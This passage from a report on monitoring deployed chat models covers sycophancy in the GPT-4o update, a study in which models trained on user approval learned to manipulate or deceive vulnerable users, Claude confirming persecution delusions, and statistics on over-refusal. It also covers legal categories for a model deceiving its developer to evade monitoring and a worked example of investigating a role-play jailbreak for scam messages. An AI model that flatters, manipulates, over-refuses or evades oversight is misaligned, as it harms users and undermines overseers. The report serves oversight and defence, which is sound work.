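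The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to give users more control over the model's personality, since no single default can suit the 500 million people who use it each week. The second account puts more emphasis on the combination of changes and the gaps in testing. Neither reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

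OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned early trials with volunteers in some cases. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations, because it had not announced this one in advance.

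### What a model can learn from complaints

The GPT‑4o episode shows the danger of rewarding approval, but a complaint can contain much more information than a thumbs down. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether that information helps a model correct its answers.

The researchers took 500 difficult questions that people had asked chat models, along with answers from OpenAI's o3, and had another model plant four kinds of error in the answers, producing 2,000 flawed answers. One planted error removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Two models then revised each answer, once with a simulated user's comment on the error and once without. A stronger model, given the right correction, checked whether the error was gone. The researchers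 repeated the comparison on 1,000 examples of real users' feedback from public conversations.

| Revising model | Planted errors fixed, no feedback | Planted errors fixed, with feedback | Real complaints resolved, no feedback | Real complaints resolved, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3‑8B, a much smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

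The results on planted errors are convincing. On a sample of them, the checking model's verdicts agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.81). For real complaints, the kappa was only 0.24. The test on real complaints also favours the model given the complaint, because it measures whether the revision did what the complaint asked. A user's mistaken correction would count as a success if the model followed it.

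Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model is a poor judge of whether feedback has helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared pairs of revisions, one written with the user's feedback and one without, but didn't see the feedback itself. For the larger reviser's answers to questions with planted errors, it preferred the version written without feedback 37.8% of the time and the version written with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. In 205 of these pairs, only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, but the judge chose that version 54.6% of the time. In 215 similar pairs based on real complaints, it did so 34% of the time.

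The team suspected that a model that can't find an error alone will also fail to notice when someone else has fixed it. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of answers from the smaller model in which only one answer was right. It chose the right answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without help, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed feedback. A developer that uses a model to decide which complaints to learn from may therefore discard some of those that would improve the model most.

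These experiments tested revised answers without training a model on them. Liu and colleagues did train models, with mixed results. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna‑7B and Mistral‑7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. One method, KTO, used only whether feedback was positive or negative, making praised answers more likely and criticized ones less likely. In the other three methods, the small models learned to imitate new answers written by GPT‑4o‑mini, a stronger model. GPT‑4 then scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more detailed requests from WildBench. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat; higher is better.

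| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

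Much of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since new answers to random requests helped it greatly without feedback. Including the content of the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that what the user wants is already clear in WildBench requests, while training on complaints makes a model more likely to guess at unstated wishes.

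Personal preferences may explain part of the drop. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. In their example of feedback that should not apply to everyone, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained on the corrected recipe would learn to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Liu and colleagues don't describe filtering out this kind of feedback.

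The judge may also have missed some benefits because it wasn't given the user's complaint. When Liu and colleagues used an automatic scorer to compare new answers on LMSYS-Chat-1M, answers written using the complaint beat those written without it 19% of the time. That rose to 48% when the scorer was also given the complaint. This supports part of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' argument, but the answers that used the complaint still didn't win more often than they lost. A judge's failure to account for corrections also doesn't obviously explain a drop from 51.7 to 31.8.

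### Rewarding approval can teach manipulation

Training on approval can go wrong even if every user rates honestly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in practical settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with the rest.

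A small test could miss this. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Average ratings wouldn't reveal the manipulation either, because it would raise them. A developer would have to test the model specifically on vulnerable users, real or simulated.

The experiment used simulated users and trained directly on their approval, whereas a commercial developer combines approval with other signals. It therefore shows that the training method can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often released models do this. The GPT‑4o update was milder, and it was much easier to notice because the flattery wasn't confined to a few vulnerable people. OpenAI recognised it within days, but manipulation of one user in 50 might have lasted far longer.

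### Harm that ratings miss

Some of the most serious harms are too rare to affect an average rating. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three such problems.

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
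| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. If users rated every message, and everyone who sent a message with signs of suicidal thoughts changed its rating from thumbs up to thumbs down, the approval rate would fall by only 0.05 percentage points.

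These estimates are uncertain because real cases are rare, which is also why most misuse alerts are false. OpenAI must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and it warns that small differences in method can change the results considerably. A later estimate could rise because more users are in distress, because more of them talk to ChatGPT about it, or because OpenAI changed its definitions.

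OpenAI measures the quality of the answers separately. It estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT‑5 reduced answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in these areas. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared answers to difficult cases found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT‑4o. OpenAI's estimate uses an earlier GPT‑5 as its baseline, so the experts' results don't directly confirm it. The experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so one clinician could accept a model's answer that another would reject.

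In OpenAI's automatic tests on difficult mental health conversations, the share of answers that met the company's standards rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so neither percentage describes ordinary use.

Satisfaction can still show whether a safety measure annoys people. In a later update, OpenAI added safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI found that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries do little to worsen ordinary users' experience. The result doesn't show whether the summaries help someone in danger, because it comes from everyday chats.

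Sharma and colleagues looked for a less visible harm they call disempowerment, in which an AI model leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. Transcripts rarely show what a user values, so the team mostly measured the potential for this harm. They used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out the irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. On a set that people had also labelled, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's severity ratings were within one level of the human rating.

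Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

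In the sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was the most worrying result for anyone who trains on user ratings. The pattern held for distorted beliefs, moral judgements and personal decisions, and across subject areas.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted or made judgements against their own values, probably because the evidence for the second kind of harm often includes regret. For instance, some users had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude, then complained that it didn't sound like them. Ratings therefore seem to reflect this kind of harm mainly after the user has noticed it.

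The result shows that harmful conversations can receive high ratings, but not that the harmful parts caused those ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. The ratings also came only from users who chose to give them.

The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. When they selected the highest-scoring answer from larger sets, the share of selected answers that were disempowering changed little. Such a reward model doesn't strongly encourage disempowering replies, but developers can't rely on it to remove them.

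In some of these examples, it is unclear whether the users were wrong. In one, a tired user who hadn't eaten by 1 p.m. asked Claude to decide what they should do next. The reward model gave 0.838 to an answer that told the user to eat, take a short break and work for 45 minutes. It gave −0.139 to one that offered similar advice but left the decision to the user. Sharma and colleagues classify the first answer as disempowering, yet many people would reasonably prefer it. They accept that high ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. This is a much weaker defence of users' preferences when a model confirms a delusion.

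### When a model refuses too much

A developer can also respond to these harms by making a model too cautious. Over-refusal is the opposite error from sycophancy. Users have good reason to complain about it, but their complaints may not appear in the feedback.

Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers for each type of feedback on each of the two websites. About 2.5% of the answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% of those in WildChat were refusals, and refusals were not noticeably more common before complaints. The researchers conclude that users mostly complain about poor answers rather than refusals. But 2.5% of 1,000 is only 25 refusals, and chance could easily explain a difference between 25 and 35. The method also misses users who leave after a refusal, because they write no further message to classify. And most of the conversations are with models from 2023, so they are weak evidence about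 refusals by current ones.

Average ratings can also rise while over-refusal gets worse for one group. For example, an update might make a chat model friendlier but make it refuse many ordinary questions about drug doses, which nurses often ask.

| | Ratings before | Thumbs up before | Ratings after | Thumbs up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1,000 | 70% | 1,000 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 80% | 9,000 | 84% |
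| All users | 10,000 | 79.0% | 10,000 | 80.6% |

The overall rating rises by 1.6 percentage points, although the nurses' rating falls by 20 points. If half of the nurses then stop using the model and no longer rate it, the overall rating rises again, to 82.2%, so a developer that tracked only the overall rating would see an improvement both times.

Separate figures for each group would reveal the loss, and so would a fall in the number of ratings from nurses. A developer seldom knows its users' professions, but it can group conversations by topic, as Anthropic does with Clio. Ratings within the topic still can't show whether the refusals were wrong, because a nurse and a would-be poisoner may both give a refusal a thumbs down. Someone has to read a sample of the refused requests and count how many were harmless.

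### Targets and alarms

A developer can use a measure as a training target or as an alarm that prompts someone to investigate. A target has to be harder to game, because if a model can score better on the measure without giving better answers, training will tend to make it do so.

Of all the feedback users give, specific corrections are the best training targets. If a user points out that a command would delete every account, the developer can run the command to check. Before training on a correction, the developer should confirm that it is right and that it applies to other people who ask the same question. A model can help with these checks, but the developer should show it the user's comment, because models often overlook corrections they couldn't have made themselves.

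Developers can use side-by-side choices by users as a target for qualities that users can judge themselves, such as clarity and tone. People with relevant expertise should compare answers that involve medical facts or advice about a delusion. Even experts may disagree, so the developer should record how often they do.

Thumbs ratings work better as a warning sign than as a training signal. OpenAI says that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, so a sudden fall in ratings deserves attention. A sudden rise does too, because flattery can cause it. A developer that trains on ratings should keep their weight low enough for other signals to counteract any reward for flattery, and it needs evidence other than ratings to judge the result.

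Return visits and time spent should also be used only as alarms, because a user who depends on the model returns more often than one who has solved a problem and moved on. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction improves on rewarding a user's first reaction. But asking users later whether they regret a conversation would still miss many who came to believe something false, since most of those Sharma and colleagues identified expressed no regret.

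The number of users in distress is another warning sign that would make a bad target, because a model could reduce it by discouraging people from mentioning suicidal thoughts. The developer can instead aim to increase the share of conversations with distressed users that the model handles well by clinicians' standards.

User complaints about over-refusal show reviewers where to look. The developer can then set a target for the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, but has to pair it with the share of harmful requests that the model wrongly answers, because a model that never refused anything would score perfectly on the first measure.

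## What practitioners report and what the law requires

Like the developers of leading chat models, hospitals, government departments and software firms have to decide what to track in the AI systems they run. In 2025 the US government asked people from many such organisations what makes this monitoring difficult.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three online workshops and a review of research papers, conducted for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. The workshops took place in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal employees, one for 26 invited outsiders and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. These add up to 216 people, although the paper gives a total of over 250. The literature review started with 23 papers and ended with 87. Two reviewers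 sorted the attendees' remarks by theme, and the team classified passages from the papers in the same way.

At the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers, 42 as working for firms that deploy or distribute AI systems, 39 as outside evaluators and 24 as working for computing or hosting companies. They could choose more than one role. The breakdown does not include a figure for model developers, so the remarks may reflect the problems of these groups better than those of the companies that run the largest chat models.

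Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The last column gives an example of each for a chat model.

| Category | Question | Example for a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Answers get worse as new users bring new tasks |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | One server stops recording detector scores |
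| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Users like flattering answers |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A new jailbreak spreads |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | A product built on the model breaks the usage policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Many people stop making certain decisions themselves |

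Several of the reported difficulties apply to chat models. Attendees wanted to know how to detect when a model has become stale, and how far its performance should fall before someone acts. According to the papers, the difficulty comes from a shortage of labels, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. A chat service may never learn whether its medical advice was right, unlike a bank, which eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a loan.

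Logs are often scattered because a single answer may involve a chat model, a search tool and a detector that run on different computers and keep separate logs. If those logs don't share a conversation ID, an investigator may see that the detector flagged something but not what the user received.

Attendees also found user feedback expensive to collect and hard to trust. One expected people to answer pop-up surveys only if they were unhappy. The same bias distorts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

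Rao and colleagues found little research on how people and AI systems change each other. Suppose a model handles short questions badly and its regular users learn to write longer ones. A drift monitor would detect a change in requests that the model itself caused. If the developer then retrained the model on the longer questions, it might get even worse at the short ones that new users ask.

Reports of incidents rarely reach everyone who could use them. Attendees didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and some complained that companies have no incentive to report. Public incident databases each use different criteria. One attendee noted that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a count of incidents may rise because journalists have become more interested.

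Human factors came up more often among attendees than in the papers, which gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. This is plausible, but the number of remarks also depends on who attended and what the moderators asked.

A study like this can't show which monitoring methods work. Rao and colleagues didn't test detectors, compare costs or count how many organisations keep usable logs. Their literature search ended in June 2025. Their list is most useful to developers for checking whether a monitoring plan deals with each difficulty.

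### What developers disclose

Audits of public documents come closer to measuring what developers do, though they can only count what companies publish. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI. OpenAI may have had an internal one. It was already publishing reports on misuse, but it chose which cases to include. A framework would commit it in advance to reporting certain kinds of incidents.

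The same audit describes an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in safeguards, attempts to manipulate models or access them without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell how the companies use it. It is limited to national security and public safety, so a company that discovered a romance scam, or an update that made its model flatter users, would probably not have to tell the others.

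Usage policies give more detail about what they forbid than about what happens to people who break them. Rao and colleagues cite a study by Kevin Klyman, a member of their team, which found little public information on how developers respond to violations or whether they explain their decisions and allow appeals. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described their detectors, human reviewers and bans in some detail. Neither company says what share of conversations a person reads or how often reviewers reject a flag, and an outsider would need both figures to judge the monitoring.

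### European duties on model developers

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. Article 55(1)(c) also requires them to track and report serious incidents.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to monitoring a model after release as part of assessing systemic risk. They also commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether the model should stay in use, so evidence from monitoring can count against keeping it available.

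CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories must define these criteria in advance, which stops them from relaxing the criteria just before a launch. But each company chooses its own criteria, so two companies could find the same pattern of misuse and reach opposite decisions.

The Code also covers serious incidents. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm alliance act legal, a report must give the root cause and any related patterns that the developer found in its monitoring. A developer that kept only a daily count of flags could hardly provide either. The law firm Latham & Watkins objects that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear. A cautious company may therefore report cases that a competitor would not, and the number of reports would be a poor guide to which model causes more harm.

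These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from a year later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order corrective measures. In serious cases, it can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it had held some before August 2026. These dialogues may fix problems faster than a formal case would, but outsiders may learn less about what was wrong. The office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models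 by 2030.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

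The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

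A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

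Most of what a monitor finds falls outside this definition. The dating-app studio that used Claude deceived thousands of users, but people ran the operation, and nobody has shown losses near $1 billion. Even a $2 billion fraud wouldn't count if people directed the model throughout. A universal jailbreak for biological requests would count only once someone used it to cause harm on the required scale.

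One argument for the narrow definition is that a small office can read every report if it receives only the most serious ones. The law is also meant to avoid burdening smaller companies. But the state will receive little information about near misses, which are more common than disasters and leave more time to act. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must at least publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents.

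New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how lawmakers brought it closer to California's law. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same four kinds of incident as California. The main difference for a monitoring team is the reporting deadline, which the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets at 72 hours.

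| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Now | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First annual summary due | January 2027 | January 2028 |

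New York's reporting deadline starts running once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for its investigation to finish. It needs someone on duty who can recognise a possible incident and send an early report, which it may amend later. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

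In California, members of the public can also report incidents through a portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* provides. These reports could reveal harms that a developer's logs don't show. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, so there is no official count yet to compare with the companies' own accounts.

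### Firms that build products on a model

Many people use a chat model through another firm's product, such as a shop's customer service assistant. The two American laws don't apply to that firm unless it has also trained a frontier model. Giving someone else's model a little extra training isn't enough, because the firm itself must have used, or intend to use, computing power on that scale.

The EU places duties on firms that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), explain that Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving these systems, and treat model developers' duty under Article 55 separately. However, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers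 have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It will therefore be more than a year before these duties apply to a recruitment firm's chatbot, but the developer of the underlying model already has duties of its own.

This leaves a gap because each company has only part of the information. The recruitment firm knows its users and may hear their complaints, but it sees only its own product. The developer can compare thousands of products, but it may receive each request without knowing who sent it or what happened next. A 2024 transparency index quoted by Rao and colleagues found that developers don't know how customers use their models unless those customers monitor the use or pass on what their users report. A contract could require the firm to report harmful cases and give each end user a stable code, so the developer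 can notice one person trying many requests without learning who it is.

Models with downloadable weights are even harder to monitor. Once a firm runs its own copy, the developer has no logs of how it is used, and workshop attendees added that the developer can't recall such a model.

### How long to keep conversations

Incident reports depend on stored evidence, but storing conversations puts the people who wrote them at risk. The workshop attendees raised this conflict repeatedly. Removing names doesn't eliminate the risk, because times and details of activity can still identify someone. Sharing logs with another company or a regulator is even harder, since the law may forbid it without the user's consent.

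Some customers, including some of Anthropic's, avoid the problem by having their conversations deleted or never stored. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to ask for this, but the lack of records can also hide misuse. For example, the platform behind the blocked virus grant application reached Claude through a service that kept no records.

The main argument for keeping conversations longer is that developers often discover harm late. One family of jailbreaks in the 2023 JailbreakHub data circulated on Discord for 109 days before it appeared on prompt-sharing websites. A developer that watched only those websites and deleted conversations after 30 days would have lost the first 79 days of use, so it couldn't have run a new detector on those conversations or worked out who had been harmed. According to act legal, the Commission also warns that signs leading up to a serious incident are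 easily lost or overwritten, and it wants developers to record relevant information before anything goes wrong.

However, almost all the conversations a developer stores are harmless. On the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, storing them for 30 days would keep 30,000 harmful conversations and nearly 300 million harmless ones. Storing them for a year would multiply both numbers by about twelve. Many of the harmless conversations will concern illness, debts or a failing marriage, and a thief, a curious employee or a court order could expose them. People who know about this risk may stop asking for help they need.

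Keeping only flagged conversations for longer discards the attacks that no detector recognised. A developer could also keep a random 0.1% of the rest, which is about 300,000 conversations from a month on the invented service. If reviewers found no harm in them, the rule of three would put a low upper limit on the rate of missed harm. However, the sample would contain only about one conversation from an operation that had produced 1,000, so the developer could estimate how much harm it had missed but not investigate it. For most users, keeping flagged conversations and a sample still seems better than keeping everything. The case for longer storage is stronger for accounts already under investigation.

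Human review raises a separate worry, since a user may accept a program scanning a conversation but not a stranger reading it. Anthropic uses Clio to summarize groups of conversations. Reviewers who start from these summaries read fewer users' conversations at first than they would if they read each flagged one. But an investigator still has to open the original conversations to check whether a summary is right.

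A user may accept monitoring for misuse but not consent to a future model learning from the conversation. Respecting that choice changes the training sample. Suppose nurses account for 10% of conversations, and 20% of nurses agree to training, compared with 50% of everyone else. Nurses then supply only about 4% of the conversations available for training, and the next model may serve them worse. The developer can correct this without using anything from those who refused, either by giving more weight to conversations from nurses who agreed or by paying nurses to write examples.

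### Who has to track each signal

The legal duties are strongest for catastrophic harm and weakest for the everyday quality of answers.

| Signal | Who has to track it | Rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| User traffic | Signatories of the EU Code, where new uses affect systemic risk | Monitoring after release | Ordinary changes in topics, countries and languages |
| Jailbreaks | The same signatories, where a jailbreak affects systemic risk | Monitoring after release; no automatic report in California or New York | Jailbreaks that expose only lesser harms |
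| Misuse | Developers of models with systemic risk in the EU; frontier developers in California and, from 2027, New York | Reports of serious incidents (EU) or critical safety incidents (states) | Most scams, propaganda and surveillance under the state laws; unclear reporting criteria in the EU Code |
| Satisfaction | Nobody specifically | None of these rules; NIST lists user feedback under human factors, without any legal force | Sycophancy and over-refusal, unless they contribute to a reportable incident |

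## How the signals change safeguards and training

The reporting rules let developers decide how to fix the problems their monitoring finds. A fix can be as small as closing one account or as large as another round of training, and almost every kind has some downside for harmless users.

### From a report to a closed case

Suppose a researcher reports a new jailbreak to the developer of the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, a role-play prompt that gets the chat model to write scam messages.

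Staff start by reproducing the jailbreak. They give the model 100 requests about fraud and 100 about other harms, with and without the jailbreak prompt, and try each one five times because the model may refuse once and then answer. With the prompt, the number of fraud requests the model answers at least once rises from 3 to 64. For other harms, it rises only from 2 to 5, so the jailbreak works for fraud but isn't universal.

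To measure how far the jailbreak has spread, they then search the past 30 days for conversations with a similar meaning and find 400, the earliest from 19 days before the report. Reviewers read them all and count 210 jailbreak attempts, 130 of which got a harmful answer, and 190 harmless role-play games. The existing detector flagged only 21 of the 210 attempts. Six linked accounts made 70 of the attempts, asking for the same message in dozens of versions, so staff close those accounts the same day.

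The developer next decides how urgent the rest of the repair is. Anthropic has proposed rating a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what users can do with existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The scam jailbreak is easy to use, but weaker models can also write scam messages, and the jailbreak helps little with other harmful tasks. The developer can therefore spend a week on a lasting repair instead of withdrawing the model.

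Staff retrain one version of the detector on the jailbreaks alone and another on both the jailbreaks and the harmless role-play games. They test both versions on conversations left out of the training data.

| Share flagged | Old detector | Retrained on jailbreaks only | Retrained with harmless role-play added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of the new jailbreak | 10% | 96% | 92% |
| Older jailbreaks | 95% | 94% | 95% |
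| Harmless role-play | 0.5% | 6% | 0.6% |

If role-play makes up 2% of traffic, users have about 200,000 role-play conversations a day. The detector trained on jailbreaks alone would wrongly flag 12,000 of them, up from 1,000, and would catch about six more jailbreak attempts a day. The detector also trained on harmless games would catch almost as many attempts and add only 200 false alerts.

The developer first runs that version in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic without blocking anything, and then turns it on for 1% of users. These users have about 100,000 conversations a day, which normally produce about 110 alerts. If staff had chosen the wrong version, alerts would have doubled on the first day. But this group would try the new jailbreak only about once every two weeks, so a staged release can reveal side effects long before it shows whether the repair works. Evidence on whether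 the repair works has to come from the tests on altered copies.

Staff add those copies to the tests that later models and detectors must pass. They repeat the log search every week and close the case after 60 days without a successful attempt. They keep using the tests because users in the 2023 JailbreakHub data shared some groups of jailbreaks for more than 200 days.

The repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 followed a similar process under much more pressure. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the new detector blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't show how well it blocks altered versions of the technique. When Anthropic blocks a request, it notifies the user, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

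### Choosing what to change

The developer of the invented service closed some accounts and retrained a detector, but it had other options. The speeds below are rough and differ between companies.

| Change | Speed | What it reaches | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing or limiting accounts | Hours | Those accounts only | Mistaken bans, while determined users return |
| New threshold or rule | Hours | All traffic, though a rule may catch only known wording | A lower threshold flags more harmless requests of every kind |
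| Retrained detector | Days to weeks | Similar jailbreaks too | More false alarms, or weaker detection of other jailbreaks |
| Changed system prompt | Hours to a day | Every conversation in that product | Different answers to ordinary requests |
| Restricted access | Hours | Everyone outside an approved group | Honest users lose the model or a feature |
| Further training of the model | Weeks to months | The model wherever it runs | Over-refusal or lost skills, which are hard to undo |
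| New test in the evaluation set | Days | Future versions only | False confidence if the test goes out of date |

The quick changes are often narrow or blunt. Lowering the detector's threshold enough to raise the FPR from 0.1% to 0.15% would add 5,000 false alerts a day on the invented service. The detector might still miss most of the seven daily jailbreak attempts, because the old version gave them low scores. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt in one evening during the GPT‑4o episode, but companies that use a model through the API write their own system prompts. Further training reaches those companies too, and it still protects the model if a detector fails. A developer can combine these changes by first issuing a few bans and blocking the exact wording, then retraining the detector and saving the examples for the next model.

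Repairing a weakness after the first attacks isn't always safe enough. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, argue that this approach works best when developers find jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them, update quickly, and each failure does little harm. A scam message meets the last condition reasonably well. If a handful of answers could help someone cause a disaster, the developer should first block broadly or restrict access, then refine the safeguard later.

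Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology detector because, as it explained in August 2026, waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the detector's rules to exempt harmless uses, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. Users got the model earlier, but the refusals mostly affected biologists.

Anthropic also deliberately blocks many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A weak jailbreak may therefore unlock only the harmless requests in that margin. Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind. The argument is sound, but Anthropic also decides which requests count as part of the margin.

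A developer can monitor some requests instead of simply allowing or blocking them. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into those that Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block. Monitoring is useful when a single request is ambiguous but a series of requests would reveal the user's purpose.

Users should also be able to tell when a safeguard has affected their answer. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at requests about developing leading AI models, without telling users. The blogger Simon Willison reported that the company apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible. A hidden safeguard is unfair to users and also distorts their feedback. Someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may rephrase the request or give the answer a thumbs down, and the developer could wrongly conclude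 that the model is at fault.

### How a flagged conversation becomes training data

Developers can train a detector on labeled conversations, but a chat model also has to learn what it should have answered. They can teach it this with corrected answers, preference pairs or a reward signal.

A person or another model rewrites the harmful reply. For the scam jailbreak, the corrected reply might continue the role-play but decline to write the scam message. The developer then fine-tunes the chat model on the corrected reply and discards the harmful one.

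A preference pair keeps both. The developer marks the corrected answer as chosen and the harmful answer as rejected, and trains a reward model to give the chosen one a higher score. If the scores are r_c and r_r, the usual formula for the probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer is

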